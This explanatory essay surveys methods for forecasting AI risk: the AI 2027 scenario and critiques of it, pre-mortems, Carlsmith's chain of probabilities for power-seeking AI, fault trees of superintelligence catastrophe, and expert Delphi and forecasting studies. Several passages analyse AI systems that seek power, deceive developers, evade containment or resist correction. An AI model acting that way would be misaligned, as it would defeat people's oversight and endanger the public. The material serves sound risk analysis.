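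Part of the interest in *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten judges it remarkably accurate but lists some misses, such as the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2022, about two years earlier than he predicted. The forecast's accuracy is some evidence of skill, but many people published guesses about AI in 2021, and readers now remember the ones that turned out well.

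### The argument over its models

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the models behind the dates. One model extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The modellers allowed for exponential growth, in which that length doubles at a steady rate, and for faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. One modeller put the probability of the faster growth at 45 percent in the original model.

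This kind of growth has a strange consequence. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

50 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 50 months, so the model predicts tasks of unlimited length within about four years. It also makes the starting point matter surprisingly little. Suppose the target is ten doublings above a task of four hours. A system that can already do four-hour tasks would reach it in about 33 months. A system that could manage only 15 milliseconds of work would need about 20 more doublings, yet it would arrive after 48 months, only 15 months later. With steady five-month doublings the delay would be 100 months. (The growth rates are chosen for illustration.)

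A critic made this comparison with the authors' own model, using starting points of 15 milliseconds and four hours. One of the authors conceded that the result was "probably wrong". He explained that they would have thought such rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had started from a lower level, so they had in effect fitted that part of the model to AI's current level. The defence is reasonable, but it means that the early date depended heavily on the authors' judgement about acceleration and less on measurements of what AI could do.

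The model's authors paid titotal 500 dollars for finding mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* still rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the errors made the model bad. It also defends publishing a flawed model, since doing so let readers see where the dates came from and gave other researchers something to improve. titotal's critique supports that argument, because nobody could have found the problem with the 15 milliseconds in a story that gave dates without a model. The AI Futures Project released a substantially revised model in December 2025. A month later it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

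### Marking the first year

When a scenario makes precise predictions, people can later check them against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened, and reported that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

At that pace, two years of the story would take about three. In the story, an AI system matches the best human programmers in early 2027, and that would move to early 2028. This is only a rough guide, because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and a slower start would delay that acceleration too.

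The average also depends on some awkward choices. One measure was how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it wrote the story before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A mistake about the starting level can look like slow progress. Suppose the story had the speed-up rising from 10 to 20 percent during the year, and the true figures were 2 and 12 percent. The rise would have been exactly as large as predicted. But someone who measured from the original 10 percent would see a rise of only 2 points, a fifth of the predicted pace. (These figures are invented.)

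Something like this did happen. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had reviewed the grading, one of the graders said the very low score on this measure came mostly from a changed view of the level and much less from the rate of change. The grader also pointed out that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story's predictions and had moved further ahead since the grading.

The authors graded their own predictions, but the predictions and results are public, so others can repeat the grading. A harder problem is that the first year was the most ordinary part of the scenario. Accurate predictions of revenue and test scores in 2025 are weak evidence about whether an AI system would deceive its developers in 2027, or whether the developers would notice.

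The Centre for Future Generations gave no probabilities, so its scenarios cannot be scored in a similar way. They also do not independently support *AI 2027* where the two agree, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who commented on them, and the centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as a limit for most of its own.

### Role-playing exercises

Someone writing a scenario alone has to decide what every government and company would do, whereas in a role-playing exercise other people make those decisions and can surprise the author. Intelligence Rising is the best-known exercise of this kind about AI. Teams play governments and technology companies over several rounds, choosing what research to fund, whom to cooperate with and what to keep secret. Facilitators decide the consequences of the teams' choices.

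In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games run over four years. They reported that races between teams made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Security against hacking and theft mattered more than many players expected, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

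These discoveries are useful to players. A civil servant who has spent an afternoon trying to hold an agreement together while suspecting the other side of cheating may ask better questions about how to verify a real one. Analysts can use the discoveries too, for example by adding "a participant cheats in secret" to a fault tree for the failure of a treaty.

The games' results don't measure how likely any outcome is in the real world. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of the 43 games had ended in catastrophe. That would be 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either side. But the margin would describe only how much the results vary when similar people play under the same rules. Facilitators choose those rules, including how quickly AI improves and how dangerous it is. If they made safety research require fewer resources, the share of catastrophes would probably fall,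 although nothing in the real world had changed.

The players also differ from real leaders. They play for a few hours, don't answer to voters, and know the exercise is about the dangers of AI. Some may take a risk to see what happens, while others may be more careful than they would be with a company's money at stake. Running another 43 games would not remove these biases.

### Assuming the disaster has happened

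In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a plan has failed or a disaster has occurred, then explain why. People who would hesitate to tell a colleague that a plan might fail often find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) used this approach to ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

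Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. That is far below the scale of a catastrophe, but an attack of that size could happen soon enough for people to compare it with the paper's predictions.

Casper expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This excludes only an attack using a closed model with good safeguards. He thinks the best safeguards for closed models now work well when a developer combines several layers of them, so if an attacker got past a complete set, he would have been wrong about something important.

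He also predicts that an open model could match the hacking abilities of the leading closed models of mid-2026 by around Christmas, because open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by about six months. Governments could use that date to decide when their defences need to be ready, although the gap may change.

The exercise assumes an attack in order to study its causes, so it cannot support Casper's belief that "something's eventually going to happen." His evidence for that belief is that harmful AI abilities have tended to spread once they exist, and that attackers have already used AI in hacking. He acknowledges more uncertainty about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred.

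The analysis is meant to help prevent the first attack or, if that fails, to better inform the discussion afterwards. Governments often legislate quickly after an attack, and a published analysis could help them avoid banning something that had little to do with it.

### Working backwards from a good outcome

The same reasoning can start from success. Planners describe a future they would like, ask what must have been true just before it, and repeat the question for each earlier step until they reach something people could do now. Berger's work in France was an early form of this. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, has published AI Pathways, which describes two hopeful futures with AI. In one, people build powerful AI mainly as tools they direct, and avoid making highly autonomous agents. In the other, development is spread among many groups and favours technologies that help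 people defend themselves.

The Centre for Future Generations' standoff between the United States and China contains the material for a short example:

- **The good outcome:** both countries keep to an agreement to limit military AI.
- **Just before it:** each can check that the other is complying.
- **Before that:** inspectors know where the advanced AI chips are and can monitor how the owners use them.
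- **Now:** governments set up a register of chips and pay for research on tamper-proof monitoring.

In the centre's story, the truce begins without an independently verified register, and each side suspects the other of hiding data centres.

The list works like a fault tree for a success, with its conditions under an AND gate. If each of the three earlier conditions had an even chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all three would be 1 in 8. (These figures are also invented.) Planners who want the good outcome may be tempted to skip that multiplication. They may also overlook other ways to reach that outcome, since a list built backwards from one imagined treaty includes only what that treaty needs.

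### Do these exercises improve decisions?

Most of the evidence that scenarios help consists of anecdotes from Shell, where managers credited them with much of the company's success. Many other firms copied the method, and Diffenbach reported in 1983 that 68 percent of the large organisations he surveyed used alternative scenarios, but widespread use is poor evidence that scenarios are valuable. Even at Shell, an internal review in the early 1980s found that good scenarios often led to no change in strategy, mainly because of how managers made decisions afterwards.

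Some experimental evidence supports the pre-mortem. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked volunteers to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in it than those who criticised it in other ways. That would help anyone who was too sure of a bad plan, but people who lose confidence in one plan may not choose a better one.

Evidence about AI exercises is mostly what organisers and participants say they learned. Results are hard to compare because, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges, technology foresight has no standard method. A fairer test would be to randomly assign officials to a role-playing exercise or to an ordinary briefing of the same length. Researchers could then give both groups a draft policy with several hidden flaws and count how many each group found. This would show whether the exercise had made people better at examining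 a plan, though not who was right about the future of AI.

Checking predictions against events cannot replace such a test, since a warning may prove false because people listened to it. If *AI 2027* persuaded a company to slow down, its predictions would look less accurate the following year.

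## How can an unprecedented event be given a probability?

No AI system has ever taken permanent control from humanity, so nobody can work out the probability of such an event by counting past cases. The main alternative is to split the event into steps, estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

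Analysts use the same rule to find the probability of an ending in an event tree. The rule is exact whether or not the steps are independent. Splitting an unprecedented event into steps helps because some of the steps have precedents. For example, companies have often sold products they knew were faulty, which is some guide to whether they would release a dangerous AI system.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

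*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance that people permanently lose control to AI by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. His argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals had gone wrong would have a reason to seek it and to resist anyone who tried to take it back.

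| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
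| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss destroys much of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premises 3 and 5 the lowest probabilities. On premise 3, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and thought that liability and public anger would discourage companies from using doubtful systems. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity. But he also thought that a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

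He called the result of about 5 percent "highly-unstable". Using his lowest and highest reasonable figures gave a range of about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

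The argument dates from 2021. AI agents can now do far more by themselves than they could then, and the first two premises look much less doubtful. But if a reader today treated both as certain and kept the other four figures, the product would be only 9.9 percent, not quite double the original estimate. Any larger increase would have to come from the later premises, about how the systems behave and how people respond, or from routes that the six premises leave out.

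Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own figures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the chance was at least 5 percent, a figure he called "much too low". Other reviewers thought it was too high. The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which built an interactive version of the argument, found that the reviewers' median was about 9 percent, with very large differences between their figures. A few reviewers did not give a figure for every premise because they disliked how the argument was split.

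The reviewers' answers on premise 1 were spread almost evenly from low to high. Nearly all of them put premise 6 close to certainty, so more argument about it would hardly have changed anyone's overall estimate.

### Why the product can be too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the name "multiple stage fallacy" to the mistake of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. People can make this mistake simply because they are reluctant to call anything about the future nearly certain. A comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that a creative person could add dozens of steps, such as that no freak event in physics destroys the universe first. Ten such steps would cut the total probability by about a tenth if the estimator gave each one 99 percent, and by about two thirds if each got 90 percent.

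Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, close to the original answer. But he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises, and he admitted the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

A less obvious error is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, and each has a 50 percent chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. Now suppose they share a cause, such as whether companies and governments ignore warnings. If they ignore them, every step has a probability of 0.8. If they listen, every step has a probability of 0.2. Both cases are equally likely, so each step still averages 0.5, but the chance of all six is:

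(0.5 × 0.8^6) + (0.5 × 0.2^6) = 0.131

That is 13.1 percent, more than eight times the first answer. (The figures are invented.)

The multiplication rule gives 13.1 percent too, provided the analyst updates after each step. Once the first step has happened, the chance that people are ignoring warnings rises from 50 to 80 percent. The second step therefore has a probability of (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.68. The later ones rise further:

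| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given all the earlier steps | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Few people would assign 80 percent to a step that seems about 50 percent likely. To do so, they would have to imagine a world in which five things have already gone wrong, and work out what else would probably be true in it.

Premises 4 and 5 in Carlsmith's argument probably share a cause of this kind, since a good response to early incidents would make both less likely. He seems to have allowed for this to some extent, because he wrote that things would look "dire" once premise 4 had come true. Whether his 40 percent for premise 5 is high enough is a matter of judgement.

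Dependence can also make the product too high. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting down the systems responsible. If two steps each had a 50 percent chance when considered alone, but the first reduced the chance of the second to 20 percent, the chance of both would be 10 percent, rather than the 25 percent an analyst would get by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5.

Even with perfect figures, a single chain covers only one route. Carlsmith acknowledged that someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, and that AI systems without all three APS properties might also seek power. He therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and thought he would add a percentage point or two. At a workshop on the MTAIR model, participants also objected to the trillion-dollar step, because an AI system could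 gain control quietly, by manipulating people and applying economic pressure, without first causing damage on that scale.

Soares has argued that it may be more natural to list what must go right for humanity to survive than what must go wrong. The choice of list can greatly change the estimate when little is known about the steps. Someone who knows nothing about six steps might give each a probability of 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 1.6 percent probability of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 98.4 percent if survival requires them all.

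Analysts can list what must go right for survival or what must go wrong for catastrophe, and neither list is correct by default. If many developers could build a dangerous system and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, survival requires a lot to go right. If people can notice trouble and improvise, as they have with other dangers, catastrophe requires a lot to go wrong. Analysts need to settle this disagreement about the world, or at least state it, before they multiply any probabilities.

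### How a persuasive chain can hide a weak link

A product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. If the true figure for premise 5 were 1 percent, Carlsmith's total would fall from about 5 percent to 0.13 percent, even if his other estimates were right. Readers can miss an improbable premise when the ones around it sound reasonable.

A weak claim is especially easy to miss in a premise that makes several claims at once. Premise 3 is about how hard it is to build a safe system, but it also requires that unsafe systems look attractive enough to use. A reader who agrees with the first part may accept the whole premise without thinking about the second. Some of the workshop's participants wanted to split the premise in two.

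*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. It separates the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power to achieve their own goals. A researcher might show, for example, that a system had learned the wrong goal without showing that it would ever try to gain power.

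The workshop raised another problem with premise 4. Even if safe systems are hard to build, some developers might succeed and use theirs to defend everyone else. An estimate for premise 4 therefore has to cover worlds where safe systems protect people from dangerous ones, worlds where early incidents have led to strict laws, and worlds where one dangerous system has improved too fast for anyone to respond. Probably few people work through all of these before they write down a number such as 65 percent.

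More premises would make these differences visible, but they would also give modest estimators more chances to lower the overall probability. Carlsmith points out that using fewer premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things need to happen. It is sensible to split the argument in more than one way and investigate any large difference between the answers. None of these versions includes the chance that the whole argument is wrong, which needs a separate estimate.

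### Several routes in one model

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree instead of a single chain. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI system far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold:

- It is possible for an AI system to become that intelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds a system capable of starting the process, which they call a "seed AI".
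- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

So far this resembles Carlsmith's list, but several of the conditions branch into different ways of meeting them. For instance, someone could create a seed AI by inventing a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Many of the branches include an "other" category, as Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios did. Boxes at the side show where a safeguard would act, so an analyst can see that a review board might stop one kind of project but not another.

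Barrett and Baum were also unsure how to connect some parts of the tree. Developers might make an AI system's goals safe before it starts to improve itself, or correct the goals while it is improving. If either measure is enough on its own, the goals are unsafe only if both fail, so the tree needs an AND gate. If both measures are necessary, the goals are unsafe if either fails, so the tree needs an OR gate. They wrote "AND/OR?" on the diagram and suggested giving each version a probability.

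Suppose, for illustration, that each measure independently fails 30 percent of the time. The chance of unsafe goals is 9 percent if both measures must fail (an AND gate) and 51 percent if one failure is enough (an OR gate). If the two versions are equally likely, the average is 30 percent. Better tests of either measure could refine the estimate of its failure rate, but finding out which gate is right would matter more. Barrett and Baum concluded that one of the main uncertainties was which combination of measures would make the goals safe.

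They gave no probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated three of the six conditions, using a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two men disagree about each of the three:

- **Containment.** Bostrom thinks an AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it learned to deceive people.
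- **Goals that people give it.** Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to build into a machine. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most things, but not extraordinarily hard.
- **Goals that it develops.** Bostrom expects an AI system to protect whatever goals it already has. Goertzel thinks that very intelligent minds may come to share similar values, which might be acceptable to humans.

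Baum and colleagues turned these positions into numbers themselves and decided how much weight to give each man on each point. The last two columns below come from replacing the weighted average for one condition with one man's figure and leaving the other two conditions unchanged.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Total if Bostrom is right here | Total if Goertzel is right here |
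|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| It does not develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90% | 27% | 14% |

Bostrom's figures alone give a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, Goertzel's give 10 percent, and the weighted combination gives 25 percent. The dispute about whether people can give an AI system safe goals has the largest effect on the result. Settling the dispute about containment would change little, but this is partly because Baum and colleagues assumed that the two men's views on it differ by only ten percentage points.

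The totals deserve very little trust. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 100 percent for convenience, although they thought one of them, that someone would build a seed AI, was far from certain. If the chance of someone building one were 10 percent, every total would be a tenth as large. They said they had made the estimates "with little effort", mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

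Some of the reasoning is also out of date. They favoured Goertzel on containment partly because AI in 2017 was far from able to outwit people with a web of lies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time. This doesn't show that developers couldn't catch the deception, but the 10 percent weight on Bostrom's view now needs a better defence.

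The model is more useful for thinking about a particular safeguard. Isolating an AI system from the outside world should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also give the system fewer chances to learn what people value, which would make unsafe goals more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that isolation lowered the probability of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5. An engineer who looked only at containment would see a 20 percent improvement, but the product of the two probabilities would be 0.2 with or without isolation, so the overall risk would be unchanged.

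### Probabilities that are themselves uncertain

MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument lets users enter their own six probabilities, choose which reviewers to trust, and decide how much weight to give general reasons for doubting such arguments. The plan was to combine several rival models eventually, but this version contains only one in detail. It therefore shows the disagreement between experts better than it shows the different ways a disaster could happen.

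Its main addition is to replace each single probability with a range. The builders treated the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample and fitted a curve to them. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for each premise from its curve, multiplied the six values, and repeated this many times. Starting with Carlsmith's figures and widening the ranges lowered the median result from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent.

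It would be strange if people became safer by knowing less. A small invented example shows what is happening. Two steps must both occur, and the analyst is equally unsure whether each has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the uncertainties are independent, there are three possible products:

| Product | Chance that it is the right one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% |
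| 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 25% |

The median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, which is what the analyst would have got by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5. Anyone who wants to know how likely the disaster is, given all their uncertainty, needs the mean. In the MTAIR model the mean barely moved as the ranges widened, so the fall in the median was no reason to feel safer. If the model had listed the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe, wider ranges would have raised the median chance of catastrophe.

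The mean does change if the uncertainties are connected. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the formula is:

mean of xy = (mean of x × mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities tend to rise and fall together. If the two steps above are either both 0.1 or both 0.9, with equal chance, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean of their product rises from 0.25 to 0.41. MTAIR's builders accepted that the real covariances were probably not zero, but their model treated the six premises as independent. It could therefore show that the width of each range makes little difference to the mean, but not how much the links between the premises matter.

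In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss Bayesian networks as a way to represent such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events affect which others, with a probability for each event under every combination of its causes. The six-step example with a shared cause needs 13 numbers, one for the cause and two for each step. If every step could depend on every earlier one in any way, the network would need 63. Jackson and colleagues warn that reliable figures for these networks are hard to get from experts, and report that there is still no consensus on how best to model AI risk.

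Lohn doubts that experts should be asked for a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what he calls the "belief" in a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is four in six. Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, based on the sides they had seen, but that number wouldn't show that half the die was still unseen.

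Two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent. One might have enough evidence to be 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. The other might be only 0.1 percent certain that it will and 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and admit ignorance about the rest. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is. The answers would still depend on judgement, and the second expert would have trouble defending a figure as exact as 0.1 percent. But a policymaker would learn that one good experiment might completely change the second expert's mind, while the first would probably need much more persuading.

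## How much do expert panels and forecasters tell us?

Carlsmith's six probabilities were one person's judgement, and his reviewers gave theirs separately. Combining many people's estimates can cancel out some individual errors and bring in knowledge that no single analyst has. Researchers have tried this for AI risk with Delphi processes, in which experts read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates, and with forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score and reward people for answering questions whose answers will later be known.

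### A Delphi process, round by round

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's judgement without letting its most senior or most talkative member decide the result. The experts never meet. In the first round, each expert privately gives estimates and reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, with the names removed. In the second round, the experts can change their estimates. Later rounds repeat the process.

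Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 percent, and after reading the comments they move to 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent. The median is 5 percent in both rounds, but the mean falls from 13.6 to 8 percent. Journalists could report either that the estimate had dropped below 10 percent or that it hadn't changed, depending on whether they used the mean or the median.

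The reason for the shift also matters. The two most worried experts may have found that they had misread the question, which is the kind of error Delphi is meant to remove. Or they may have felt uncomfortable giving answers so far from everyone else's. Anonymity protects people from pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but they can still see how most of the group answered.

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published the largest study of this kind on AI in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming practical, cost-effective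 efforts by governments and organisations.

In later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the comments, and a summary of those comments. The form already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. About four in five experts completed all three rounds.

### Eighteen risks above 10 percent

The study counts as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five of those 18 stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

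| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 percent with safeguards were environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm.

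The count of 18 is uncertain. The margin of error for false information runs from 8.9 to 18.1 percent, so a different sample of similar experts might have put it below the 10 percent threshold. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the definitions of harm could also move a risk across the threshold, and that they chose 10 percent only as a convenient reference level. The margins show how much the panel's average might vary, but not how far it might be from the truth.

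The averages are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. As in the five-person example, a few very high answers can raise a mean well above the typical expert's answer.

The two columns are also hard to compare because Saeri and colleagues kept the description of practical safeguards short, fearing that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. One expert may have pictured a few audits and another an international licensing regime. The fall from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks shows that experts think safeguards would help, but governments can't use it to decide which safeguards to adopt.

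### Why nobody should add the figures

The probabilities of the 18 risks above 10 percent cannot be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they total more than 180 percent. Assuming the risks are independent is also unjustified. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. But if a single disaster would account for all of the catastrophes the experts had in mind, the chance would be no higher than the largest figure in the table, 21.5 percent. The study did not ask for an overall probability, and its results cannot narrow that range. MIT's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) also warns against combining the probabilities.

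The categories overlap because they mix causes with effects. Suppose two companies race to release a model, the model can help design weapons, and a terrorist uses it to kill a million people. That event belongs under competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. In a fault tree, the three would sit on one branch, with competition near the bottom. Different experts also rated different risks, according to what they said they knew about, so an analyst who added up the ratings would be combining the views of different groups of people.

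Even one row is hard to interpret. Under weapons and cyberattacks, a wave of computer crime that cost 100 billion dollars and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and so would an engineered pandemic that killed a million people. The 21 percent could be nearly all computer crime or nearly all pandemics, and a government would prepare for the two very differently. The thresholds also differ in severity. If a government valued preventing one death at 10 million dollars, a million deaths would equal 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that some of their other thresholds, such as permanent authoritarian rule, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

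Harms that most people wouldn't call a disaster may also meet the financial threshold. One expert wrote that it would be hard for practical measures to keep the cost of discrimination by AI systems below 20 billion dollars a year, which adds up to 100 billion over five years without any single dramatic event. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the threshold from 10 billion dollars because some risks cause more damage than that every year.

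Another expert asked whether the study meant all the harm associated with AI or only the uplift, which is the harm beyond the baseline risk that would exist without AI. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients would never get, many of the deaths might have happened without the formula. Experts who interpreted "harm" differently were therefore answering different questions.

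Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that people would not tolerate risks this high in nuclear power or aviation. That is a fair reason for concern, but engineers in those industries can base their figures on component tests and long operating records. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of what experts believe.

### A tournament about extinction

Tournament organisers want questions whose answers nobody can dispute. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, this makes scoring possible but leaves out much of the messiness of real problems. "Will an AI system win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030?" is a good tournament question, but "Will people have lost control of the future?" is not, because people could argue about the answer for decades.

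The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked about both the near future and the end of the century. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, on questions that mostly resolved within two years. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, first making their own forecasts and then discussing them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. Experts also exchanged arguments with superforecasters.

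Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. These bonuses give people a reason to take questions about the distant future seriously, but they reward participants for predicting each other's opinions, and most participants may be wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports large gaps between the two groups. The table includes their median forecasts for extinction caused by AI.

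| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here meant that more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, died within five years, so these figures can't be compared with the MIT study's. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

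Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the participants did not reach an agreed estimate, although the organisers had hoped to get one by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format, in which they typed comments to anonymous strangers and could wait more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A livelier format might have produced more agreement, but the results suggest that the disagreement had more fundamental causes.

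The participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave similar answers to 45 questions about the next few years, but disagreed about what would happen after that. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general sense of how fragile the world is could explain this pattern, and learning more about AI might do little to change that sense.

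### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems did | Experts | Superforecasters |
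|---|---|---|
| Reached their actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Reached their actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reached their actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
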